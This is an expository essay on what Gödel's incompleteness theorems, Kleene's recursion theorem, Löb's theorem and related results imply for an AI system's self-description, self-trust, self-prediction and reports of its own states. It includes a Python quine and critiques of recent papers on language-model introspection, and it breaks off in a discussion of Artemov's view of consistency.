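# What incompleteness theorems imply for AI self-knowledge and introspective reports

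## What do the theorems say, and what is self-knowledge?

The logician Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. They concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a computer program could list every provable sentence. A system is consistent if its rules never lead to a contradiction. The first theorem is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has sentences in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

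The proofs use sentences that refer indirectly to the system they belong to, and many readers have taken the theorems to limit self-knowledge in general. Hofstadter (1979), in *An Eternal Golden Braid*, suggested that once a system can represent its own structure well enough, the limiting theorems of logic and computation guarantee that it can never represent itself completely. Newer versions of this idea are explicitly about AI. Spivack, in *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, presents the title's claim as a theorem of the same family as Gödel's. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an AI agent cannot in general determine how far ahead its own predictions stay accurate. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) has a main theorem on the "incompleteness of syntactic self-perception".

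Whether a claim such as "No AI can fully know itself" is right depends on what the system would have to know. This could be the text of its own program, whether its reasoning ever leads to a contradiction, what it will do tomorrow, or what is in its memory now. Programmers routinely write programs that print their own complete text, but nobody can write a program that determines, for every program including itself, whether that program will ever stop. The claim doesn't distinguish between such cases, and doing so requires the exact statements of the theorems.

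### Formal systems

A formal system has a language, which is a fixed set of symbols and a rule for which strings of them count as sentences. Some of the sentences are axioms. Rules of inference allow new sentences to be derived from earlier ones, and a proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A computer must be able to check whether a given list of sentences is a proof. A computer can therefore also list everything the system proves, by running through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and printing the last line of every string that passes the check.

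The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition, multiplication and equality, and logical words such as "not", "for all" and "there exists". Its axioms are a few basic facts about these operations and the principle of induction (if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it). This is enough to state and prove much of number theory, for instance that for every number there is a larger prime.

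A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can prove false sentences. A system is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. An inconsistent system is trivially complete, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence.

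### Turing machines and the halting problem

In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, Gödel proved his result for one particular system and its extensions. To state it for formal systems in general, logicians needed an exact definition of a "mechanical" procedure. A few years later, Alan Turing provided the definition that convinced Gödel. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols, one square at a time, on an endless tape. Nearly everyone accepts that some Turing machine can work out anything a person or computer can work out by following fixed rules. The table of instructions can be written as a number or a text, called the machine's code, so a machine can take another machine's code or its own as input.

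Formal systems and Turing machines are equivalent for present purposes. Koellner (2018) points out in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that, by a basic theorem, the sentences provable in a formal system are exactly the output of a corresponding machine. This is why a theorem about proofs can have consequences for computers.

Some programs eventually halt and others run forever. The halting problem is to write a single program that takes any program and any input and correctly determines whether that program halts on that input. No such program exists. Suppose one did, and call it H. We could then use H to write a second program, D, which takes the code of a program p and runs H to check whether p halts on its own code. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "never halts", D stops. When D runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what H outputs,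 so H is wrong about D.

This trick, called the diagonal construction, builds a program or a sentence that refers to itself and contradicts whatever result the method under test gives for it. The argument rules out only a method that is right every time. H has to fail on D, but it may be right about a billion other programs, and anyone can see that the program "print hello, then stop" will stop.

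The halting problem yields a rough form of incompleteness. Suppose some sound formal system could prove or disprove every sentence of the form "program p halts on input x". Then a computer could solve the halting problem for any p and x by listing the system's theorems until that sentence or its negation turned up. Since no computer can do this, every sound system able to express such sentences leaves at least one of them undecided. If the system has enough arithmetic to follow a computation step by step, it can prove that a program halts whenever it does, so every undecided sentence is about a program that runs forever on the given input.

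### The first incompleteness theorem

The theorem proper gets by with consistency in place of soundness. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives, with an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936, it has three hypotheses. Let F be a system such that

1. a program can list the axioms of F;
2. F contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, or can translate it into its own terms;
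3. F is consistent.

Then there is a sentence in the language of F that F neither proves nor disproves.

The "certain amount" is small. Robinson arithmetic, usually called Q, is enough. It has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and no induction.

If any one of the hypotheses doesn't hold, the conclusion can fail. A system whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no program can list those axioms. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication, is complete, and so is Alfred Tarski's system for Euclidean geometry. More surprisingly, the elementary theory of the real numbers is also complete. It has both addition and multiplication but no way to single out the whole numbers among the reals. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it leaves no sentence undecided.

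The proof starts by numbering sentences. Gödel gave each symbol a number, for instance 1 for "0" and 3 for "S", which means "the next number after". He then encoded a string of symbols as a product of primes, with 2 raised to the first symbol's number, 3 to the second's, 5 to the third's, and so on. The expression "S0", a name for the number one, gets the number 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Factoring 24 gives the expression back. Proofs are lists of sentences, so they get numbers in a similar way, and facts about which sentences follow from which become facts about numbers.

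Checking a proof is mechanical, so a computer can check the relation Proof(n, m), which holds when n is the number of a proof in F of the sentence with number m. Even Q can prove each true instance of this relation and disprove each false one. The provability predicate Prov(m) is the arithmetic formula "there exists an n such that Proof(n, m)", which is true of exactly the numbers of sentences provable in F. If F proves a sentence A, that proof has a specific number, so F can also prove Prov(⌜A⌝), where ⌜A⌝ is the number of A. But if F does not prove A, no finite search through proofs can establish this, and F may be unable to prove that A is unprovable.

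The third ingredient is the diagonal construction again, now applied to sentences. Take any property P that the language can express. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the numeral for x into the formula with number x has property P". B is itself a formula, so it has a number, b. B(b) is true exactly when the sentence that results from putting the numeral for b into the formula with number b has property P. But the formula with number b is B, so that sentence is B(b) itself. So for every expressible property P there is a sentence D for which F proves "D if and only if D has property P". This is not viciously circular because, as Gödel noted, such a sentence is about one definite formula, described by a recipe, and that formula turns out only afterwards, and in a way by accident, to be the sentence itself.

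Apply the construction to the property of *not* being provable in F. The outcome is the Gödel sentence G, for which F proves

G ↔ not-Prov(⌜G⌝).

Suppose F proved G. Then some number would encode a proof of G, and because F can check that proof, F would prove Prov(⌜G⌝). F would then also prove not-G by the equivalence, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is true exactly when F does not prove it, G is true.

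If F is consistent, G is true and F cannot prove it, but consistency alone does not rule out F proving not-G. If F did prove not-G, it would prove that some number is the number of a proof of G, while also proving of 0, 1, 2 and every other particular number that it is not. Such a system would be badly mistaken, but it could still be consistent. Gödel therefore made a slightly stronger assumption, in effect that F proves no false sentence of the form "there exists a number with such-and-such a checkable property". Rosser removed this extra assumption by using a different sentence, one that is true exactly when every proof of it in F comes with a proof of its negation that has a smaller number. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, treats the unprovability of G separately from the unprovability of not-G because only the latter requires more than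 consistency.

### The second incompleteness theorem

F can express its own consistency as the claim that it does not prove some absurd sentence, such as 0 = 1. This claim, not-Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), is called Con(F). By the second theorem, F does not prove Con(F) if F is consistent, a program can list its axioms, and F contains somewhat more arithmetic than Q (a modest amount of induction is enough).

The argument above, "if F is consistent, then F does not prove G", is reasoning about numbers, so a system with the extra arithmetic can carry it out. F therefore proves "if Con(F), then G". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which it does not do if it is consistent. *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (Feferman 2006) recounts that John von Neumann heard Gödel announce the first theorem in September 1930, worked out this consequence himself, and wrote to Gödel about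 it that November, three days after the journal had received Gödel's paper.

The theorem has a further hypothesis that popular accounts leave out. The provability predicate in Con(F) must behave like provability, which logicians spell out in three conditions. If F proves A, then F proves Prov(⌜A⌝). F proves that whenever an implication and its first half are provable, so is its second half. And F proves that whenever A is provable, Prov(⌜A⌝) is provable too. Rosser built his sentence from an artificial predicate that, for a consistent F, is true of exactly the same sentences as Prov. But F easily proves the consistency statement written with that predicate. The theorem therefore depends on how a system represents its own proofs as well as on what it can prove.

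It also gives an example of a consistent system that is not sound. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) as an axiom produces no contradiction. The enlarged system is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, which shows that a system can prove something false about itself. Gödel mentioned the possibility of such systems in 1931.

### Unprovable in which system?

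In the first theorem, "unprovable" means "unprovable in F", and the word has no definite meaning here unless a system is named. The common popular version, "there are truths that nobody can prove", therefore misstates the theorem.

Any sentence that F leaves open is provable in some other system, if only in one that has it as an axiom. Adding Con(F) to F gives a system that proves G, because F already proves "if Con(F), then G". For PA, consistency can be proved instead of added as an axiom. Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 with a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers. The usual axioms of set theory prove it too, so set theory proves the Gödel sentence of PA. Gödel had remarked in a 1931 footnote that his undecidable sentences become decidable once sets of a higher type are added to the system. The logician Rachael Alvir draws on the same point in Wolchover's *What Do Gödel's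 Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* Asked for the moral of the theorems, she says they leave open whether any mathematical question is undecidable in every acceptable system.

The stronger system has its own Gödel sentence, and so does the one after that. No extension is complete as long as it stays consistent and a program can list its axioms. Each system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, but another system may prove it easily, so there is no single truth that all machines fail to prove.

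This sentence is also a statement of arithmetic, which limits what we can conclude from it about other subjects. Feferman discusses the argument that Gödel's theorem rules out a final theory of physics. He replies that if the laws of physics are part of a system that includes arithmetic, the system leaves some arithmetical sentences undecided, but its physical laws might still be complete as physics. He quotes with approval the logician Torkel Franzén, who holds that nothing in the theorem excludes a complete theory of stars, ghosts and cats, provided that statements about them can't be read as statements about whole numbers. One can make the same reply about a machine's knowledge of itself. A system may be incomplete about arithmetic and still have every fact about, say, the present contents of its memory.

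### Four kinds of self-knowledge

What a system might know about itself falls into at least four kinds.

| Kind | What the system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | a correct specification of its own program | a program prints its own source text |
| Self-trust | it holds or proves that its own reasoning is consistent or sound | a theorem prover proves that it will never prove 0 = 1 |
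| Self-prediction | it states in advance what it will do, or would do on a given input | a chatbot states whether it would refuse a certain request, and later gets that request |
| State report | it makes a statement about an internal state it is in | a language model states which word it is about to use, and researchers compare this with the activations, the numbers passing through its network |

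Having one of these does not imply having the others. The program D from the halting proof can have access to its complete source code, but this does not help H predict whether D halts. A thermostat that displays its target temperature correctly reports an internal state but has no description of itself. A full and accurate source text also does not settle whether the reasoning it specifies is consistent. The axioms of PA fit on a page, but PA does not prove Con(PA).

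Different theorems apply to different kinds of self-knowledge. Kleene's recursion theorem concerns self-description and gives a positive result, that a program can obtain and use its own code. The second incompleteness theorem and the related Löb's theorem concern self-trust. Löb's theorem determines when a system can prove that, if it can prove a given sentence, that sentence is true. The undecidability of the halting problem limits self-prediction, as does Rice's theorem, which extends the result to other questions about what programs compute. None of these theorems is about a system's present internal state, and whether a report of that state is accurate seems to be a question for experiment.

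### Testing a claim

When someone claims that incompleteness stops an AI from knowing something about itself, we should ask which theorem the claim relies on, which hypotheses that theorem requires, and whether the AI meets them.

Sometimes the inquiry ends at the first question because the argument doesn't use an incompleteness theorem. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) compares its own impossibility results to Gödel's, but states that this is a historical analogy and that its results do not follow from his. Some papers in the area don't make this distinction clear.

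A computer program that proves theorems from the axioms of PA passes all three. The relevant theorem is the second incompleteness theorem, a program can list the axioms, PA contains enough arithmetic, and practically every mathematician believes PA is consistent. So the program will never prove Con(PA), however long it runs and whatever hardware it uses. If the axioms are replaced with those of Tarski's geometry, the argument fails at the second hypothesis, because that system is complete.

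Consistency, the third hypothesis, is harder to establish than the rest. Cheng gives a short proof that no program can decide in general, from a machine's code, whether the sentences the machine lists are consistent. The system also may not get its knowledge by deduction. *Gödel's Theorem*, an online essay on misuses of the result, points out that the theorem applies to deduction from axioms, which is far from the only source of knowledge. For example, a program can read a value from its own memory without deducing anything.

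To apply either incompleteness theorem to a chatbot, one must first specify which formal system is meant. Because the chatbot runs on a computer, a program could list the sentences it would produce. But those sentences include many contradictions, and a chatbot that asserts two things does not necessarily assert everything that follows from them.

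## Can a program contain a complete description of itself?

The usual argument that a program cannot contain a complete description of itself is about size. According to this argument, a complete description of a system must be at least as large as the system, and a description that is part of the system must also contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Programs seem to be a clear case. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) points out that the simplest program that outputs a text Q has the form "print Q". This program is longer than Q, so no program of that form outputs all of its own text.

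The argument depends on the description being a word-for-word quotation. A program can instead hold a shorter text and instructions that expand it into the whole program.

### A program that prints itself

Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template, the text between the quotation marks, as s. In the template, \n stands for a line break, %r marks a gap that Python fills with quoted text, and %% stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap in s with s itself and prints the result. The output builds up as follows.

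1. The template begins with "s = ", so the output does too.
2. At %r, Python inserts the whole template in quotation marks, with the line break written as \n again. The output now matches the program's first line.
3. After a line break comes the rest of the template, in which %% turns into %. This matches the second line.

The template has 20 characters and the program has 40, counting the line break. The lecture notes *Recursion Theorem* show the same trick in English. The text is the instruction "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes", followed by the same instruction in quotation marks. Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the entire original text.

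The Python program never inspects itself. Lawrence University's *A machine that prints its own description* explains that such machines only behave as if they could see their own descriptions. If we add a space before the last parenthesis of the second line, the program still runs but prints its text without the space, so its self-description is wrong. A program that opened its own file and printed the contents would print the space too, but it would depend on an operating system to find and read the file.

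### Kleene's second recursion theorem

Printing is only one thing a program can do with its own text. The general result is Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. According to Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Kleene stated and proved it in the last two lines of a section of a short 1938 note. In terms of programs, it is this:

For every program T that takes two inputs, there is a program R such that, for every input w, R(w) = T(⟨R⟩, w).

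Here ⟨R⟩ is the text of R, and if T runs forever on those inputs, so does R. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) describes T as a "blueprint" for what a program should do with its own code. The programmer writes T as though its first input will be the finished program's text. By the theorem, T can then be converted into R, which does the same thing without receiving its own text as input.

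The proof requires a mechanical way to fix one of a program's inputs. Given the text P of a two-input program and some text y, let fix(P, y) be the text of the program "on input w, run P on y and w".

1. Write a program B that, on inputs x and w, computes fix(x, x) and then runs T on fix(x, x) and w.
2. Let b be the text of B, and let R be the program with the text fix(b, b).
3. On input w, R runs B on b and w. B then computes fix(b, b), which is the text of R, and runs T on that text and w.

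The text b inside R has the same role as the template s in the Python program. Giving B its own text is the same step as giving a formula its own number, which produced the Gödel sentence. That proof used the diagonal construction to show a limit on what a system can do, but the construction also shows that every programming language has programs that contain complete descriptions of themselves.

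A computer can carry out all three steps, so there is a program that converts any T into the matching R. Lecture notes from San José State University therefore treat "obtain your own description" as an instruction that a programmer may use anywhere. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) uses the theorem to construct a program that prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. The theorem also lets Turing machines use recursion, which their instruction tables do not provide. To compute the factorial of n, a machine can return 1 if n is 0, and otherwise obtain its own code, run it on n − 1 and multiply the result by n.

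A program can simulate itself in the same way. It obtains its text, runs an interpreter on that text for, say, a thousand steps, and then uses the record of those steps. Without the step limit, each copy would simulate another and the run would never end. Even with the limit, the program can simulate only the beginning of its own run, because simulating the steps takes time too.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

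John von Neumann reached a similar design in the late 1940s while thinking about reproduction. Machines that build other machines usually build simpler ones, but living things have offspring as complex as themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his solution. An imaginary machine floats among a practically unlimited supply of elementary parts. It consists of a constructor A, which builds any machine from a description, a copier B, which duplicates any description without interpreting it, and a controller C. A tape attached to the machine holds a description of A, B and C together.

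To reproduce the machine, C first has B make two copies of the tape. A then follows one copy to build a new A, B and C from loose parts. Finally, C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The regress stops because the tape does not describe itself. The offspring still gets a tape because B copies it. In the Python program, the template likewise appears twice in the output, once as expanded text and once as a quotation. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) gives DNA as a biological example of self-reference, and compares programs that use their own code with a pair of an active "subject" and a passive "object".

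The design also determines which changes the offspring inherit. If an accident alters the tape, the offspring has the altered tape and a body built from it. If it alters only A, and A still works, the offspring doesn't inherit the change, because it is built from the unaltered tape. The extra space in the Python program disappeared from the output for the same reason.

### What a memory cannot hold

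The argument from size is correct about a different kind of description, a record of everything currently in memory. Suppose a machine has N bits of memory and reserves M of them for a record of the whole. The memory has 2^N possible states, but the record has only 2^M possible values, and each value can correctly describe at most one state. So at most 2^M states contain a correct record of themselves. If N is 8 and M is 3, that is at most 8 states out of 256. A literal copy of the state would take up all N bits.

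This is compatible with Kleene's theorem. The counting argument rules out a record that is correct for every possible state of the memory, but a program's text can stay the same while the memory changes. A short text can also specify a much larger system. If a deterministic machine gets no outside input, its program, its starting contents and the number of steps so far determine every bit of its current memory. The machine may have room for all three, but it would need memory beyond the N bits to write out the full state separately.

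Physicists and philosophers have studied the same limit for observers. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random. The theorem assumes that the observer is a proper part of the system, as *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) notes, and that anything the observer learns is reflected in the observer's own state. The observer therefore cannot distinguish two states of the whole system that are identical in the observer's part. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that in the classical case such pairs exist because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. If the observer is 3 bits of an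 8-bit system, the system's 256 states fall into 8 groups of 32, and the observer can at best work out which group the system is in.

Breuer's theorem still allows a lot of self-measurement. A robot can measure its battery charge, processor temperature and joint positions, because it has room to record them. The classical version involves no arithmetic or provability, so I would not call it a form of Gödel's theorem.

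Some later arguments do use a diagonal construction, but they need further assumptions. Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, concludes that an observer cannot perfectly observe some of its own yes-or-no properties, where a perfect observation gives the right answer in every state of the observed system. Aerts assumes that an observer that can test a yes-or-no property can also test it with the answers swapped. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, assumes that measuring a property always changes it. He grants that in classical physics one could in principle make the change as small as one likes, while quantum mechanics sets a minimum. This argument is weak when applied to a program that inspects its own memory, because a computer can read a stored bit without changing it.

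### Having the code without knowing what it does

Svozil also uses the recursion theorem to show that any system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself. He adds that this is "no entitlement to omniscience", because the halting problem still makes some of the system's behaviour unpredictable.

A program can obtain its own complete text, then list the theorems of PA one by one and halt if it reaches 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, this program never halts, but PA cannot prove that, because doing so would amount to proving Con(PA). More information about the program's text would not help, because PA can already express every fact about which instructions the program contains.

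### Language models and their weights

A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers, often billions, set by training. In one forward pass, the network uses the text so far to compute probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Saying that a model "has" its own weights could mean two things.

A developer can give a model tools, such as a command line on the computer that holds its weight files. The model can then look up any particular weight or run a second copy of itself on a test input, like the Python program that opens its own file. The obstacle is practical, because the weights don't fit in the model's context window (the text it can take in at once). Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, while a window of a million tokens holds a few megabytes. The model would have to work with samples and summaries, or have other programs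 do the analysis.

Without tools, the model can use only what its forward pass computes. The weights determine how the network transforms its activations, but this doesn't give the model a list of the weights to report. Similarly, a pocket calculator can multiply correctly without being able to display its circuit diagram. Training might still give a network some information about its own weights, and Kleene's theorem does not settle whether it has.

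Zhang and colleagues try to connect the theorem to current models. They construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself, which then does the same. They conjecture that only a system with this kind of architecture can keep improving itself without outside help, and they call the required level of self-modelling the "introspection threshold".

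Their derivation contains a slip that is easy to repair. They use Hartley Rogers's version of the theorem, in which every computable transformation of program texts leaves the behavior of some program unchanged. When the transformation is "simulate, evaluate and modify", this yields a program that behaves like its own modified version, but they need one that *outputs* its modified version. Kleene's version gives them one directly, if T is the program that simulates, evaluates and modifies whatever text it receives.

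They also prove that a suitable starting program can reach any program text through a series of self-modifications. That includes worse programs, so the result doesn't guarantee improvement, as they acknowledge. Their proof that the architecture is necessary covers finite, self-contained programs that can deliberately modify every part of themselves, but not systems that rely on outside tools or improve only some of their parts.

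Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", partly because there is no established evidence that deployed models can access and control their own weights. They call this an "architectural assessment" and say it does not follow directly from Kleene's theorem alone. They are right. The theorem establishes that programs with full access to their own code exist, so it cannot by itself show that any particular system lacks such access.

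One of their architectural arguments also seems wrong to me. They hold that a bare model can only describe itself approximately, because its weights are numerical and not symbolic. But a computer stores each weight as a fixed number of bits, so a weight file is as exact a text as the Python program above. A programmer could combine the weights, the code that runs the network and a template for that code into one program that prints itself exactly. The program would need only one copy of the weights, since it could both run and print them. Whether a deployed model has access to its own weights and code depends on how its developers set it up, and the same model may have that access as an agent with file permissions but not in a chat window.

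## Can a system prove that its own reasoning is sound?

A theorem prover that has its own complete text can look up every axiom and rule it uses. To justify trusting its own reasoning, it would also have to prove that the sentences it derives are true, or at least that they never contradict each other. The second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove even its own consistency. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb worked out exactly how much of its own soundness such a system can prove.

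### Löb's theorem

A system F cannot express its own soundness in a single sentence because, as Alfred Tarski showed, no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the numbers of the true sentences. But F can express it piece by piece. For each sentence A there is the claim

Prov(⌜A⌝) → A,

which means that if F proves A, then A. Löb's theorem is that F proves this claim only if F proves A itself. PA proves "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. If PA is consistent, it does not prove "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5".

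According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024), Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that are true exactly when the system F proves them. Löb's theorem implies that F proves every such sentence, so they are all true.

The proof uses the diagonal construction and the three conditions on Prov from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose F proves Prov(A) → A (leaving out the corner brackets from here on). The diagonal construction yields a sentence L for which F proves "L if and only if (Prov(L) → A)". F then proves each of these lines:

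1. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → A), because F proves that L implies Prov(L) → A.
2. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)), because whenever an implication and its first half are provable, so is its second half.
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)), by the third condition.
4. Prov(L) → Prov(A), from lines 2 and 3.
5. Prov(L) → A, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, which is equivalent to line 5.
7. Prov(L), because F has just proved L.
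8. A, from lines 5 and 7.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is a contradiction. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) derives it the same way. Con(F) is the sentence not-Prov(0 = 1). If F proved Con(F), it would also prove "Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1", because an implication is true when its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, F would then prove 0 = 1, so a consistent F cannot prove Con(F).

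The restriction applies when PA is given only that some proof of A exists. For any particular number n, PA proves "if n encodes a proof of A, then A". Either n encodes such a proof, in which case PA proves A, or it doesn't, in which case PA can prove that by a finite check. So PA can get from any specific proof of A to A, but it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

### A reasoner that asserts its own consistency

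Chalmers (1995) applied the argument to belief instead of proof in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, crediting the central idea to Daryl McCullough. The paper reviews a book in which the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that no formal system captures human reasoning. Chalmers's reasoner can be a person, a program or anything else with beliefs about arithmetic and about its own beliefs. B(A) means that the reasoner believes A, and to "assert" a sentence is to believe it with complete certainty.

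The reasoner uses ordinary logic, and Chalmers makes four further assumptions about it:

- Noticing: whenever it asserts A, it also asserts B(A).
- Modus ponens: it asserts that if it believes A and believes "if A then C", it also believes C.
- Knowing that it notices: it asserts that if it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- Claimed consistency: it asserts that it does not believe 0 = 1.

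If it can also do as much arithmetic as PA, the diagonal construction provides a sentence G for which it asserts "G if and only if not-B(G)". It can then assert the following lines, which shorten Chalmers's derivation slightly:

1. B(G) → B(not-B(G)), because it has asserted that G implies not-B(G).
2. B(G) → B(B(G)), because it knows that it notices its beliefs.
3. B(G) → B(0 = 1), because the two beliefs in lines 1 and 2 contradict each other.
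4. not-B(G), from line 3 and its claimed consistency.
5. G, which is equivalent to line 4.
6. B(G), because it notices that it has asserted G.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The derivation never uses the assumption that a program could list the reasoner's beliefs, so the same contradiction follows for a reasoner that no computer could simulate.

*Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough, 1995), a review of Penrose's book, gives an example of a theory whose theorems no program can list but that still cannot prove its own consistency. The theory consists of the usual axioms of set theory together with every true sentence of arithmetic. The second incompleteness theorem does not apply to the set of true arithmetical sentences alone, because the language of arithmetic has no formula for "is a theorem of this theory", while the language of set theory has one for the combined theory. Whether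 the incompleteness theorem applies therefore depends on whether a theory can express what its own theorems are, and not only on whether a program can list them.

McCullough also describes a case without any arithmetic, in which scientists have put probes in a subject's brain that make a "yes" or "no" light flash according to how the subject believes a question should be answered. They ask, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the subject believes that it won't, it flashes, and if the subject believes that it will, the "yes" light flashes instead. The subject can avoid an error only by forming no belief, in which case the right answer is "no", as any bystander can see. A subject who was certain of never being wrong could reason this through, conclude "no", and thereby be wrong. McCullough points out that being more intelligent would not help the subject.

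### Which assumption should the reasoner give up?

Chalmers gives up claimed consistency. He thinks we may well be sound, but that "we cannot know unassailably that we are sound". The reasoner loses little, since it can still be consistent, keep all its mathematical beliefs, and be very confident that they don't conflict, as long as it doesn't reason from their consistency as if it were certain.

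Ahrenbach examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which make all four assumptions (for knowledge, consistency follows from the principle that whatever an agent knows is true). These logics are consistent as long as their language has no sentences like G. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents must allow such sentences, because humans clearly can formulate them. He treats noticing and modus ponens as fixed features of this family of logics, and is not prepared to defend giving up the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. That leaves the third assumption to give up, that the agent always knows what it knows. Without it, line 2 of the derivation fails.

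One of Ahrenbach's supporting points is weak. He says the standard logics often already include self-reference, in the definition of common knowledge (A is true, and everybody knows this whole statement). But logicians can add common knowledge to the standard logic of knowledge without producing a contradiction. The trouble comes from sentences like G, which are true exactly when the agent does *not* believe them.

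A third option is to deny that any formula B can express the reasoner's beliefs, which would make G impossible to construct. McCullough considers this option for human beings and concludes that no mathematics, computable or not, could then describe the mind.

The first three assumptions describe an idealised knower. Real people, and programs with limited time and memory, fail to notice many of their beliefs and to draw many of the consequences. A person or program that is certain of its own consistency may therefore never reach this contradiction. The argument shows only that a coherent ideal of reasoning does not include such certainty.

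### Other ways to establish consistency

A stronger system can prove the consistency of a weaker one. Let PA₀ be PA, let PA₁ be PA₀ with Con(PA₀) as an extra axiom, let PA₂ be PA₁ with Con(PA₁), and so on. Each system proves that the one before it is consistent. McCullough imagines a mathematician who keeps adding axioms this way, notices that the additions follow a rule, and combines all the systems into one. That system doesn't prove its own consistency either, so the mathematician starts adding axioms again. At every stage, the reasoning behind the mathematician's latest addition is not yet in the system. A system that formalised all of the mathematician's reasoning, including every future step, would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

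Evidence of a system's consistency can also come from outside mathematics. Chalmers notes that a system F could learn through perception that F is consistent, and that a contradiction would arise only if F could establish this entirely from its own resources. Mathematicians have been deriving theorems from the axioms of PA since the 1880s and have never found a contradiction, which is good inductive evidence that there isn't one. Such evidence can mislead. Gottlob Frege worked for years on a system for the foundations of arithmetic that turned out to be inconsistent. But the same kind of evidence supports most of what anyone knows.

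Some weak systems can prove their own consistency. The logician Dan Willard constructed theories of arithmetic whose basic operations are subtraction and division. They can express that 3 × 4 = 12, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. The usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem requires the system to prove that certain enormous code numbers exist, and Willard's theories are too weak to do so. He could therefore give them an axiom that the theory, including this axiom, is consistent (in some versions, only for a restricted style of proof). Adding the same kind of axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, by the second incompleteness theorem.

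Another way around the theorem is to change how the system represents its own consistency, as Rosser's artificial predicate does. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a deliberately trivial example. If we redefine "provable" as "provable and not the sentence 0 = 1", the system can prove that 0 = 1 is not "provable". The redefined predicate doesn't satisfy the three conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

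In 1960 Solomon Feferman found a subtler example, in which only the description of the axioms changes. Call a system "cautious PA" if it includes an axiom of PA only when that axiom and all those listed before it are jointly consistent. If PA is consistent, cautious PA has exactly the same axioms as PA. PA proves that cautious PA is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use finitely many axioms, and the last of these on the list would have been excluded. But PA cannot prove that cautious PA and PA are the same system. So PA can prove the consistency of a system that is in fact PA, as long as the description does not let PA prove that the two are the same.

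### Does arithmetic prove its own consistency after all?

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks the standard sentence Con(PA) misrepresents the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA). In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he argues that PA does prove its own consistency when that consistency is stated properly.

Artemov objects that Con(PA) is too strong. It is one sentence about all numbers, and the axioms of PA also hold in structures that contain elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures Con(PA) is false, because one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = 1". No such element encodes an actual proof, which is always a finite list of sentences. Artemov therefore takes consistency to be an infinite series of sentences: "0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1",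 and so on.

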